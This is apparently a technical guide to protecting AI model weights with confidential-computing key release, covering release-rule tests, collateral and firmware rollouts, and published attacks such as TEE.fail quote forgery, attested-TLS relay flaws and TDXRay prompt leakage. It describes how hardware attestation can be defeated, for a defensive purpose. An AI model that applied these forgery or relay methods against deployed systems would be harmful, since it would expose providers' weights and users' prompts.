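The simplest tests need no special hardware. Open Policy Agent, the engine that runs Rego rules, can apply a release rule to a file of claims. The provider saves the claims from one good attestation, makes a copy for each condition and changes one value in each copy. For example, the provider sets `debug` to true in one copy, which the rule should reject. Another copy should omit `debug`, because a missing claim can have a different effect from a wrong one. The provider can then check the test by deleting the `debug` line from the rule. If the altered claims still fail, another line is causing the refusal.

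The provider needs a deliberately misconfigured test server to check that a real guest in debug mode produces a token with `debug` set to true, because edited claims can't confirm this. On such a server, a single change can easily break two conditions. For instance, testing the two-server substitution requires a guest altered to accept a GPU report from another server, and the alteration changes the guest's measurement. The production broker would refuse the new measurement regardless of the GPU report, so the provider should approve it on a separate test broker, where only the binding check can stop the release.

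NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists nine tests for confidential virtual machines, which NVIDIA has also adapted for Kubernetes. The table below combines these tests with NVIDIA's list of the components that should report each failure.

| Change made | Expected result | Component that should raise it | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Test key released, but only after attestation succeeds | None | Guest logs, verifier's decision, key-release audit |
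| Unapproved guest image, container image or agent rules | No key | Verifier | Denial with the image or measurement |
| Different virtual firmware, processor count, disk image or GPU assignment | No key | Launch software or verifier | Denial with the changed measurement |
| GPU out of confidential mode | Launch, attestation or key release fails | Drivers, GPU management tools or verifier | GPU state or attestation reason |
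| Expired or missing collateral | Attestation fails before key release | Verifier or known-good-value service | Error and collateral identifier |
| Broker or key store down, or policy denial | Workload stops with a usable error | Key broker | Error class, key, request and policy version |
| Model key disabled by the provider | Decryption fails at start-up | Key broker | Denial with the key and policy version, start-up error |
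| Remote login, debugging or memory dump attempted | Access fails, or follows a controlled emergency procedure | Guest, launch policy or Kubernetes | Denial log without model data |
| Model file or key rotated | New key works, retired key doesn't | Key broker | New digests and audit record |

The third column matters because a failed launch doesn't always test the provider's policy. NVIDIA counts the GPU test as passed if the pod fails to launch, but in the running example the customer controls the launch software and could remove that check. The tester should bypass the customer's checks and repeat the test until the verifier or the broker refuses.

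NVIDIA's list also leaves out several conditions in the running example's release rule. The provider has to add tests for a replayed GPU report, a GPU report from another server, a guest in debug mode, genuine but outdated firmware, an untested combination of approved parts, and an approved guest that requests someone else's key.

### A harmless key and fake evidence

None of these tests should put the real model key at risk. Red Hat's instructions, for example, use a secret containing only the word "success". In the running example, the rule names the model key's path, so a test key under another path would need a different rule, and the tests would check that rule instead of the production one. It is better to give the test broker an exact copy of the production rule and store 32 random bytes under the model key's path.

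Red Hat's GPU test starts a container with one GPU, runs a command inside it to fetch the secret, and looks for success messages in Trustee's log. This works only if the agent's rules let someone run commands in the container, which production rules must forbid. Under production rules, the container's own start-up program has to fetch the test key.

Some test tools don't use the hardware. NVIDIA warns that the resource request in its Trustee quickstart always calls the sample attester, which generates fake evidence. The quickstart ends with "Access denied by policy", and NVIDIA treats this as success because it shows that the request reached the policy engine. The denial doesn't show that Trustee checks measurements, since the default rule refuses the fake device whatever measurements it reports. A beginner might loosen the rule until the request succeeds, and the broker would then release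 keys without evidence from a real chip. A custom release rule replaces the default one, including its refusal of the fake device, so the provider should keep one test that submits sample evidence and expects a denial.

### What each change does to the evidence

Planned changes should follow a fixed order. The provider measures the new version on a test machine, approves the result, adds it to the accepted values, rolls the version out, repeats the tests and removes the old value. Removing the old value too early makes the customer's next restart fail, while never removing it lets the administrator return to the old version at any time.

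| Change | What differs in the evidence | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| CPU firmware | Security versions; on AMD, also the signing key | Fetch new certificates and check whether the server needs a restart |
| GPU firmware | VBIOS version and some GPU measurements | Confirm that NVIDIA has published the manifest |
| GPU driver | Driver version in the GPU report, and the guest's disk hash | Change both values in the same row |
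| Guest image | Launch measurement or runtime registers | Archive the old values |
| Container | Image digest in the agent's rules, so the initdata hash | Sign the new image |
| Model | Nothing in either chip's report, unless measured settings pin the model | Register the new manifest digest and create a new key |
| Verifier or broker | Nothing on the server, but perhaps the token's claims | Repeat every test, including those that should succeed |

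According to IETF notes, AMD's certificates are specific to a firmware level, so a server with new firmware will fail attestation if the verifier's cache holds only the old certificate.

NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* tells operators to "preserve rollback values" when they change the guest. The provider should keep these values in its records, not on the accepted list. If an update goes wrong, somebody can approve the old value again for a limited time.

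Verifier updates are easy to neglect because nothing changes on the customer's server. In August 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed a flaw in its quote verification library, which could return too little detail for customers to judge a platform's security. NVIDIA requires positive and negative tests and a check of the audit log for updates to the verifier or the broker.

Evidence can also change when nobody has updated anything. On some Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA's diagnostics can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel, and this repair alters the GPU's measurements. Drivers before version 550.127.05 don't recognise the repair as legitimate, so a sound GPU fails attestation. The remedy is a newer driver, which in the running example requires a new guest image and a new row of tested values, so the customer could wait days to use a sound machine. Even during that delay, the provider should not accept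 failed GPU measurements, because the rule would then accept altered firmware too.

### Security updates from the chip makers

Intel numbers each round of security fixes that affects attestation. After a new round, the verifier needs new collateral to recognise unpatched machines as out of date. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* dates round 20 to August 12, 2025, and round 21, which concerns only TDX, to February 10, 2026.

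A verifier gets the new collateral on those dates only if it requests the "early" version. According to Scott_R_Intel's *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, the default is the "standard" version, which follows twelve months later. A verifier with default settings therefore still uses round 20 in December 2026. It can report a TDX server without February's fixes as "UpToDate" until February 10, 2027, so the release rule's `tcb_status` line would catch such a server a year late.

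Intel's early collateral can lock out properly patched machines. For round 19, it required a BIOS update on some Ice Lake and Coffee Lake processors, although loading new microcode from the operating system should have been enough. *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* attributes the error to an oversight in updates from mid-May 2025, which Intel planned to correct on August 8. Customers then had to refresh their caches, and server operators had to obtain new certificates.

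Intel also lets a verifier request a particular round between the standard and early ones. This option suits the running example best, because the provider can move to a new round once the customer has installed the fix.

The provider sets the minimum versions for AMD processors itself, and a security bulletin may require different ones for each processor generation. In February 2025 AMD disclosed a flaw that let a server's administrator load malicious microcode and break into confidential guests. The fix raised the minimum SNP firmware version to 24 on Milan processors and 23 on Genoa, and it appeared in attestation only after a BIOS update and a reboot. AMD listed an April target for the server makers' Turin update. A provider that raised every minimum in February could have rejected Turin servers whose owners did not yet have an update to install.

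According to Intel, a processor can no longer get a positive attestation result after the first round of fixes that follows its end-of-servicing date. The provider should check that date before agreeing to a customer's hardware.

### One rollout, February 2026

Suppose the customer's server has a fifth-generation Xeon processor, for which round 21 requires version 1.5.24 of the TDX module. The provider's verifier uses round 20, and the tested row contains the old module's security version. The rollout might go like this:

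| Date | Step | Module that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| February 10 | Intel publishes round 21; the provider keeps its verifier on round 20 | Old |
| February 12 | The provider installs the new module on its test server and records the evidence | Old |
| February 16 | Two people approve a new row after the tests pass on the test broker | Old |
| February 17 | The provider adds the row to the production broker | Old and new |
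| February 21 | The customer installs the module and restarts; the guest receives the model key | Old and new |
| February 23 | The provider confirms in the audit log that the guest used the new row, and repeats the tests | Old and new |
| February 24 | The provider removes the old row and moves its verifier to round 21 | New |

The overlap lasts seven days, but the old module remains acceptable for fourteen days after Intel discloses the module's flaws. A verifier using early collateral would have reported the old module as out of date from February 10. The rule would then have refused any restart before the update, even though the old row was still on the list. If attackers were already exploiting one of the flaws, refusing those restarts would be right, and the provider should skip the overlap.

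After removing the old row, the provider runs the rule on claims saved from the old module and expects a refusal. It should run this test once with the old status and once with "OutOfDate", because either the missing row or the new status could cause the refusal by itself.

If the hypervisor can replace the TDX module without stopping the guest, the new row must also cover the module version that was running when the guest launched.

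### Why a withdrawal takes effect late

Removing an approved value stops future approvals after a delay that depends on where the value was stored. If it was in the rows of the release rule, the removal applies to the next key request after the broker loads the updated rule. If it was among the verifier's known-good values, the removal affects only new tokens, so a guest can still use an old one.

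Suppose the provider withdraws a guest image from the verifier's list at 10:00 and the change takes five minutes to reach the verifier. A guest running that image can still attest at 10:04 and get a valid token, which it can use until 10:09 if tokens last five minutes, or until 18:04 if they last eight hours.

A guest that received the key at 9:00 already has it in memory and can keep serving the model for months, because it no longer needs the broker. NVIDIA's test for a disabled key has the same limit, since it checks that decryption fails at start-up.

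The provider can shorten this delay with a lease. For example, the measured guest software could attest again every 12 hours and erase the key and the weights if it goes 24 hours without a new approval. The guest has to treat a missing response as a refusal, because the customer can cut its connection to the broker. It also needs a clock that the host can't slow down. The drawback is that a broker outage of more than 24 hours stops a healthy service, and restarting it means loading all 140 GB again.

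A lease can't recover anything that has already leaked. If a flaw in the withdrawn image let an administrator copy the weights, erasing them from the guest doesn't remove the copy.

### Expired collateral and two real incidents

A verifier that can't download new collateral can apply a composite policy only until the first piece of required cached data expires. Intel sets its TDX collateral to expire 30 days after download. NVIDIA's revocation responses can expire much sooner; a sample in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* is valid for 24 hours. Caching can't extend that period, because the software described in NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* keeps each response only until it expires or reaches the operator's own limit, whichever comes first. If the provider's verifier lost its internet connection on March 1, it could check Intel's evidence until March 31 but might have to refuse GPUs from March 2.

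Curtis (2025) reported such a failure on May 22, 2025, in *Azure THIM has expired*. His company's services couldn't start because Azure's cache was serving expired Intel data, which he dated to 2023. His post is the only account and doesn't record when the problem ended, but it shows that a cache can cause an outage when its operator fails to refresh it.

Phala's *2025-08-29 prod6 attestation generation failure* (2025) describes an outage on one of the company's servers. The Intel service that produces TDX quotes failed after a network problem at 23:43 UTC. No guest on the server could get attestation, and no new guest could start. Phala was not monitoring the service and learned of the failure from a customer 71 minutes later. Engineers restarted the service at 02:43 and confirmed a full recovery at 03:05, after 201 minutes.

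This outage came from a failed service on the server itself, not from the policy or the verifier, so in the running example the customer would have to keep that service working. The provider can still detect such a failure early by having a small test guest on the same server request the test key every ten minutes.

Revocation data can be out of date before they expire. In November 2025, after researchers had produced fake quotes with a genuine Intel key, Intel updated its revocation lists and asked operators of verifiers to download them. It noted that the sample verification tool published with the attack would continue to accept the fakes because it used an old cached list. A verifier that refreshes its collateral only when it expires could also accept such fakes for up to 30 days. Daily downloads would reduce that to a day, and the 30-day expiry would still let the verifier keep working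 through a long interruption in downloads.

### When the check can't finish

If the verifier can't reach a service it needs, it should retry, and if that fails, the broker should refuse to release the key. Releasing it anyway would give an attacker an easy way around the policy. For example, if the verifier runs at the customer's site, the administrator can block its connection to the revocation service, and a GPU with a revoked certificate would then pass.

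This choice also depends on how the provider's code calls the verifier. Intel's quote verification function can accept expired collateral and report the expiry in a separate value. A program that ignores this value will accept the expired collateral without an error message.

Refusing is more disruptive when guests start often. NVIDIA sets a monthly availability target of 99% for its attestation services, which allows 7.2 hours of downtime in a 30-day month. Maintenance and gaps shorter than 15 minutes don't count as downtime, and the remedy for missing the target is a longer subscription. A policy that also relied on a second service with the same target could be unavailable for about 14 hours a month. This is tolerable in the running example, because the guest may start only once a month and an outage doesn't affect it once it has started. A company that starts new guests every few minutes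 to follow demand would notice every interruption.

Caches and spare capacity are better remedies than writing exceptions into the rule. Intel offers a caching service so that attestation doesn't depend on a live connection to its servers, and Red Hat shows how to run three copies of Trustee. If a company passes cached NVIDIA results on to its own users, NVIDIA's terms require it to publish how often it caches and to report revocations promptly.

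A limited exception may be justified for revocation data. Anjuna's *Troubleshooting* describes a product that refuses AMD guests if the revocation list is missing or stale, but lets an administrator suspend the check for a fixed period in an emergency. During that period, the provider risks accepting a recently revoked chip, but the other checks continue to work. An exception for measurements would be much worse because any guest software could then receive the key.

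### Rotating keys and certificates

To replace a wrapping key, the provider creates the new key under a new name, wraps the data key with it and delivers the newly wrapped data key to the customer. The provider allows both names until the guest has restarted with the new one, then disables the old name and confirms that the broker refuses it.

Certificate renewal can cause a less obvious lockout. Red Hat's instructions create a broker certificate that lasts 365 days. If the provider puts that certificate in initdata so the guest can recognise the real broker, replacing the certificate changes the initdata hash. The release rule will reject the updated guest until someone approves a new row, and a guest with the old initdata won't trust the broker's new certificate. The provider has to add the row and deliver the new initdata before the certificate expires. Alternatively, it can put its own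 signing authority's certificate in initdata and issue broker certificates from that authority, so that renewing them leaves the hash unchanged.

### Shutting down key release

The provider also needs a way to stop all releases at once, for example if someone has stolen a signing key or a chip flaw has no fix yet. The quickest method is to replace the release rule with a single line, `default allow := false`. Deleting the key would also work, but to recover, the provider would need a backup, or a new key and a new delivery to the customer.

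NVIDIA's change-control guides call for a documented authority, an audit record and a recovery procedure. The record should cover who stopped key release, why, what it affected and how recovery is approved. Changes to the rules normally need two people, but one person on duty should be able to stop release, and restoring it should take two. Stopping release over a false alarm prevents restarts for an hour or two, while waiting for a second person to approve the stop could expose the provider's weights to theft.

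The provider can rehearse this on the test broker by stopping release, restarting a test guest, checking that the guest fails with an error identifying the key and the policy version, and then restoring the rule. The rehearsal should include a guest that is already running, because the shutdown won't affect it until its lease ends. Without a lease, the provider would have to ask the customer to stop the guest, and the customer's administrator may be the suspect.

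## How a passing check can still mislead

A release rule compares values. It can't detect that the key that signed them has been extracted from its chip, that they came from a different machine than the one at the other end of the connection, or that an intruder has taken over the approved software. Research published in 2025 and 2026 shows how each of these can happen while every comparison succeeds.

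### Keys taken from genuine processors

Data travel between a server's processor and its memory modules over wires called the memory bus. Someone who opens the server can fit an interposer, a small circuit board, between a module and its socket and record the traffic. The processor encrypts what it writes, so the recording contains only ciphertext. But current server chips encrypt deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext. An observer can see when a value repeats, which for some programs is enough to work out a secret.

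Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, summarise an attack of this kind that they disclosed in October 2025. They built the equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They attacked a machine that Intel's data rated "UpToDate" and recovered the private key of the Intel program that certifies each server's attestation key. They could then certify their own keys and sign any TDX report they liked, on any computer.

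Such a forgery would satisfy every line of the release rule in the running example. The forger copies the approved measurements and initdata hash into the quote and sets the debug flag to zero. The forger also knows the broker's nonce and can hash it with a new public key and a GPU report to produce the caller-chosen data. The certificate belongs to a genuine, fully patched processor, so `tcb_status` is correct too. The GPU report can come from another computer, because there is no approved guest to ensure that it comes from the guest's own GPU.

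Chuang and colleagues tested this on applications built with dstack, Phala's software for running containers in TDX guests. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. A notebook server and a chat interface for a language model then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without hardware protection.

Better protection for the attestation key wouldn't solve the whole problem. In a test on the blockchain system Secret Network, the team took the application's own key from protected memory instead of the attestation key, and this gave them the network's master key. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they recovered signing keys from a standard encryption library inside a confidential guest. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but it doesn't hide ciphertext on the memory bus. The AMD attack exposes a guest's secrets but doesn't forge AMD's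 reports. In the running example, that could be just as damaging if the same method worked on the key that the guest presents to the broker.

Two related attacks came out shortly before. Intel (2025) describes WireTap as passive, since it only reads ciphertext, and Battering RAM as active, since it redirects memory addresses to read and write protected data. According to Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, both attacks use interposers that work only with DDR4, the older type of memory, so neither team could test TDX. But De Meulemeester (2026), who worked on Battering RAM, describes forging attestation reports on AMD SEV-SNP systems with the latest firmware.

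### The makers' position

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the new research doesn't change Intel's earlier statement that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position, and AMD plans no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption in existing processors.

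Without a fix, policy authors have no new security version to require. A rule that requires the latest firmware will therefore keep accepting machines vulnerable to this attack for as long as they are in service.

The makers' position is reasonable for a cloud data centre, where the operator guards the building and rents machines to strangers. It fits the running example badly, because the provider wants protection from the company that owns the server, and that company can open the case at any time.

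Chuang and colleagues also broke BuilderNet, a system that assembles blocks for the Ethereum blockchain. Flashbots, the company behind it, responded much as the chip makers had. It said that the researchers had attacked a non-production copy in a laboratory and that the live system restricts who may operate the hardware. This defence is sound, but it depends on trusting the people with access to the machines, and attestation was supposed to reduce the need for that trust.

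### Lists of approved machines

A stolen Intel key exposes only one processor's identity, but as Keysight explains, a verifier can't detect that a stolen key signed a quote. A thief who breaks one processor anywhere in the world can therefore pass the check under any policy that accepts all genuine processors.

A verifier can block this attack by accepting only machines on an approved list. Chuang and colleagues suggest such lists, along with proof that a machine is in a secure cloud facility. The verifier should take the machine's identifier from the chip maker's certificate, because a forger can write any identifier into the report itself. A thief who bought a second-hand server and extracted its key would then fail the check.

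In the running example, the only server on the list belongs to the customer, who is also the most likely attacker. The list therefore keeps out strangers but doesn't protect the weights from the customer. To do that, the provider needs some control over who can physically access the server. It could require a third party's data centre, where neither company's staff can open the server unaccompanied. It could also settle for a sealed cabinet and regular inspections, which would reveal some tampering, but only afterwards. If the customer accepts neither, and the weights are valuable enough to justify an attack that takes $1,000 of equipment and some skill, the provider shouldn't ship them.

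The broker's log offers a small extra safeguard. A forged quote is useful only if somebody sends it to the broker, and the broker logs every request. If the guest normally starts once a month and already holds the key, a second request should raise an alarm. However, an administrator can avoid the alarm by waiting for the next scheduled restart.

For machines in somebody else's data centre, the provider also needs evidence of where they are. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, compares the large clouds on this point:

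| Cloud | Does the evidence show who holds the machine? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Google, TDX and SEV-SNP | No | Google's published firmware gives the same TDX evidence in a private laboratory |
| Azure | Yes, through the virtual TPM's certificates | Outsiders can't match the running privileged layer to its published source |
| AWS Nitro | Yes, in one signed document | No memory encryption, so the customer has to trust Amazon |

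Intel has published a format called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. The statement uses an identifier that changes after a factory reset, so a reset cancels the machine's old endorsements. The software for this format hadn't shipped when the engineer wrote. Flashbots has designed a protocol that similarly combines the chip maker's signature with the data-centre operator's. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that an organisation vouch for its own machines.

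All of these depend on the honesty and care of whoever signs. An endorsement from the customer would give the provider no assurance. Even a careful cloud company can come under legal pressure. The Ritual engineer notes that the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023. These letters demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer.

### Connections that end at the wrong machine

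In the running example, the customer's staff connect to the guest to send their prompts. In ordinary TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, the server proves that it holds the private key for a certified name. Attested TLS adds the chip's evidence to the connection. That evidence shows that some machine runs the approved software, so the client still has to make sure that the same machine will receive its data.

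*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) found that with Intel's RA-TLS and a proposed internet standard, the client never checks which server it has reached, because both protocols send attestation evidence in place of the usual certificate. Suppose a provider ships the same guest to 20 customers. All 20 guests have the same software measurements, and an attacker on the network could divert one company's prompts to another company's server. The prompts would still arrive in a protected guest. But if someone had broken the protection on one of the 20 machines, diverting traffic to it would expose the prompts of all 20 customers.

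A client can prevent diversion by checking the server's ordinary certificate as well as its evidence, or by accepting only listed machines. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, then looked for a different weakness, the relay attack, in which a machine in the middle obtains evidence from a genuine guest, presents it as its own, and receives the client's data.

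They studied protocols that send evidence during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two ends of a connection agree on keys. In these protocols the guest ties its evidence to the connection through the caller-chosen field of the CPU report. The team tested seven values for that field:

| No. | Value in the report | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Client's TLS nonce | Meta's private AI service |
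| 2 | Separate attestation nonce | – |
| 3 | Early exporter, a value computed from the client's first message | – |
| 4 | Server's public key | – |
| 5 | 2 and 3 together | – |
| 6 | 2 and 4 together | Contrast, Cocos AI 0.8.2, an industry group's prototype, Meta's updated specification |
| 7 | 2, 3 and 4 together | An earlier draft internet standard |

They modelled each protocol in ProVerif, a program that searches for message sequences that break a stated property. The property was, in outline:

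if a client accepts evidence e on a connection with key x, and a server issued e on a connection with key y, then x = y

The team tested this at three levels, one for each kind of key. The lowest covers the secret that the two sides first agree on, the next covers the key that protects the rest of the handshake, and the highest covers the key that encrypts the application's data. A method that satisfies the highest level also satisfies the other two. None of the seven methods satisfied the highest level, which protects a prompt.

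An attacker can defeat a nonce alone without stealing any secret, because a machine in the middle can pass the nonce to a genuine guest and return the answer. Adding the server's public key stops this until someone obtains the matching private key, which lets the machine in the middle complete the handshake itself. As Van Lare (2026) explains in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, the underlying problem is that the guest sends its evidence before the key that will encrypt the data exists.

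### How serious the relay flaw is

*CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), covers only versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI. According to the entry, an attacker must first extract the server's temporary TLS key, either through physical access or through a software attack that leaks secrets from the processor. The draft *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the flaw can be exploited "even without physical access". The two accounts are compatible, but the database entry is clearer that an attacker needs another weakness first. An attacker could also obtain the key if it was generated from faulty random numbers. The draft cites an AMD Zen 5 flaw in which the processor could return insufficiently random values while signalling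 success.

The draft also compares severity scores, but they don't support its conclusion that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. CVE-2026-33697 scored 7.5 out of 10, while TEE.fail has no score because the chipmakers consider it out of scope. TEE.fail's effects are worse, since a forged report defeats any method of binding. The draft's list of published advisories also includes one about Contrast's rules failing to detect some substituted images, which seems to be a separate problem.

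The vendors' replies differ. Sardar and Dubeyko's team first reported the flaw in October 2025, and there was still no patch when the database entry appeared in March 2026. Cocos AI's *Beyond the Identity Crisis* says version 0.9.0 ties the evidence to the handshake key, which is the middle of the three levels, and that its developers are still investigating the highest. In August, Cocos AI published two more advisories, both rated critical. One concerned a check that could accept AMD evidence with the caller-chosen field empty or missing. This mistake is far simpler than the one the formal analysis found.

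Edgeless Systems published an advisory for Contrast in July. The industry group archived its prototype that month, and Privasys moved to attestation after the handshake in September. According to Sardar and colleagues, Contrast and Meta's service were still vulnerable in September. Others still support attestation during the handshake, and Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026) proposed a new version in August in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*. The critics say it still leaves out any secret that the two ends share.

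### Attesting after the handshake

As a fix, Sardar's team recommends attesting after the handshake is complete. The guest can then include in its report a hash of a value derived from the established connection's secret.

A toy key exchange shows why a relay fails. Each side picks a private number, raises 5 to that power, and sends the remainder after division by 23. It then raises the number it receives to the power of its own private number and again keeps the remainder, which is the shared secret. Suppose the client picks 6, the machine in the middle picks 3, and the guest picks 15. The client and the machine in the middle then share the secret 6, while the machine in the middle and the guest share the secret 5. The guest's report contains a hash made from 5, but the client expects one made from 6, so it refuses to send its prompt. Real connections use numbers so large that the attacker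 can't search for private numbers that make the two secrets equal.

Van Lare, who works for the key-release company Anjuna, recommends a different order, which is to attest each guest first, then give it a secret and build the connection from that secret. He says this leaves a relay nothing to authenticate with. That is true only if the secret reached the right guest, so the first delivery needs a sound binding of its own. If many guests share the secret, an intruder who breaks into one can impersonate the rest. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes another design, TLSLatch, intended for services that can't change their TLS software.

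The key release in the running example uses the nonce and the guest's public key, much like method 6. The weakness matters less there because an attacker who could read the matching private key from the guest's memory could probably also read the model key a moment later. The prompt connection is more exposed, because one leaked TLS key could let an attacker collect data from many users. The customer's software should therefore check the guest's certificate and attest it after the handshake.

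### Break-ins after boot

Suppose a user sends a request that exploits an undiscovered flaw in the serving program and makes it run commands. The intruder is now inside the approved guest with the decrypted weights. The launch measurement stays the same, and the intruder has no reason to extend the runtime registers. If the verifier asks for fresh evidence, the guest can still supply a genuine report with all the approved values.

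The flaw can also be in the rules that are meant to contain the host. *GHSA-RH99-WC69-C255* (CVE Reports, 2026) describes an April advisory about Contrast. Versions before 1.19.1 generated agent rules that mishandled symbolic links (file names that point to other files) when the host copied files into the guest. An attacker could use this to extract data. The hash of the rules would still have matched, because the flawed rules were the approved ones. Users had to generate new rules with a corrected version and withdraw the old hash.

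Some attacks don't need a flaw in the guest's software. The StackWarp attack, published in January 2026, uses a defect in AMD's Zen processors to change a value that tells a program where its working data are. *StackWarp* (2026) describes this as a software attack that fully breaks the integrity of an SEV-SNP guest. The abstract highlights clouds that let two threads share a processor core, so a policy for AMD should probably use the guest-policy bit to forbid this sharing until the provider confirms that the server has a fix.

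*TDXRay* (2026) demonstrates an attack on prompts in Intel TDX guests. A language model's tokenizer looks up pieces of text in a table in memory. The host can't read the table, but it can observe which parts the guest accesses and reconstruct much of the prompt from the pattern. The tests used a Xeon 6 processor with version 2.0 of the TDX module. Attestation would still pass during the attack, because the guest is running its approved code as intended. To address this, the provider could require the serving image to use a tokenizer whose memory accesses don't depend on the text.

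### What repeated attestation can detect

Evidence collected before a connection opens says nothing about the guest's integrity while it runs, as Sardar (2025) points out. Attesting again at intervals helps with some changes but not with others:

| Change since the last check | Result of a new attestation |
|---|---|
| The guest restarted from another image | The measurement differs |
| The provider withdrew the image, or Intel declared the firmware out of date | The evidence is the same, but the verdict changes |
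| The GPU restarted with other firmware | A new GPU report differs |
| The agent started another container | Visible only if measured software records it in a runtime register |
| An intruder runs code inside an approved program | Nothing changes |
| The host infers prompts from memory accesses | Nothing changes |
| Somebody copied the weights an hour ago | Nothing changes |

More frequent checks don't fix the problems in the last three rows. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, an intruder can send out 140 GB in 112 seconds. Even with a check every minute, the intruder could send out 75 GB between two checks, and the second check would still pass.

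The provider can run a monitor in the guest that records suspicious events in the registers, such as an unexpected program starting. An intruder who later takes over the guest can switch the monitor off but can't remove an event already recorded, so the next attestation would fail. This works only if the monitor detects something before the intruder gains control, and a careful attack through the serving program might never start a new program.

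Regular restarts also help. The broker applies its current rules before releasing the key again, and if the guest's disk is read-only, restarting removes an intruder whose code is only in memory. But the attacker can break in again with the same request if the flaw is still there. Against an unknown flaw, the most useful measures are a small guest image, no remote login, outgoing connections limited to a few addresses, and a quick way to replace the serving program.

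### The audits of WhatsApp's private AI service

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, can't read them. To offer AI features such as message summaries, Meta built a service called Private Processing on AMD SEV-SNP guests and NVIDIA confidential GPUs. Two security companies examined it before launch. NCC Group (2025) began work in late January 2025, and Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues from a 12-week review, including eight of high severity.

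Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains several cases in which a client would have accepted a compromised system:

| What the auditors found | How an attacker could use it | Meta's change |
|---|---|---|
| The guest read environment variables after the measurement | Make approved software load hostile code | Restrict the characters and block dangerous variables |
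| The measurement left out the host's hardware tables | Describe a fake device with access to protected memory | Check the tables' signatures during boot |
| The client trusted the patch level in the report | Use a key from old firmware and claim a newer level | Read the level from AMD's certificate |
| Reports contained no fresh value from the client | Replay one stolen report indefinitely, along with its TLS keys | Add the client's TLS nonce |
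| The client accepted any genuine AMD processor | Use a processor compromised elsewhere | Control which processors to trust |

heise online's *WhatsApp's AI writing help promises maximum data protection* adds that the system at first had no security checks on its GPUs at all. NCC Group also found unnecessary network interfaces in the guests, through which a compromised host could have taken data out.

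Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues before launch and partly fixed four. It left the other eight unfixed, all of low or informational severity, and gave its reasons in the audit report. It also publishes the identities of its authorised machines in external logs. Such a list suits Meta better than it suits the provider in the running example, because Meta controls its own machines. Users still have to trust Meta to keep attackers, including any on its own staff, away from the hardware.

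Trail of Bits concludes that negative tests, which check what happens when a component misbehaves, would have caught many of these mistakes. The nonce fix shows a limit of such tests. Adding the client's TLS nonce stopped the replay of old reports, but relay attacks still work against this fix, which is method 1 in the list that Sardar's team tested. Trail of Bits recommends attesting a value derived from the whole handshake. Meta's updated specification instead uses method 6, which Sardar's team also found vulnerable.
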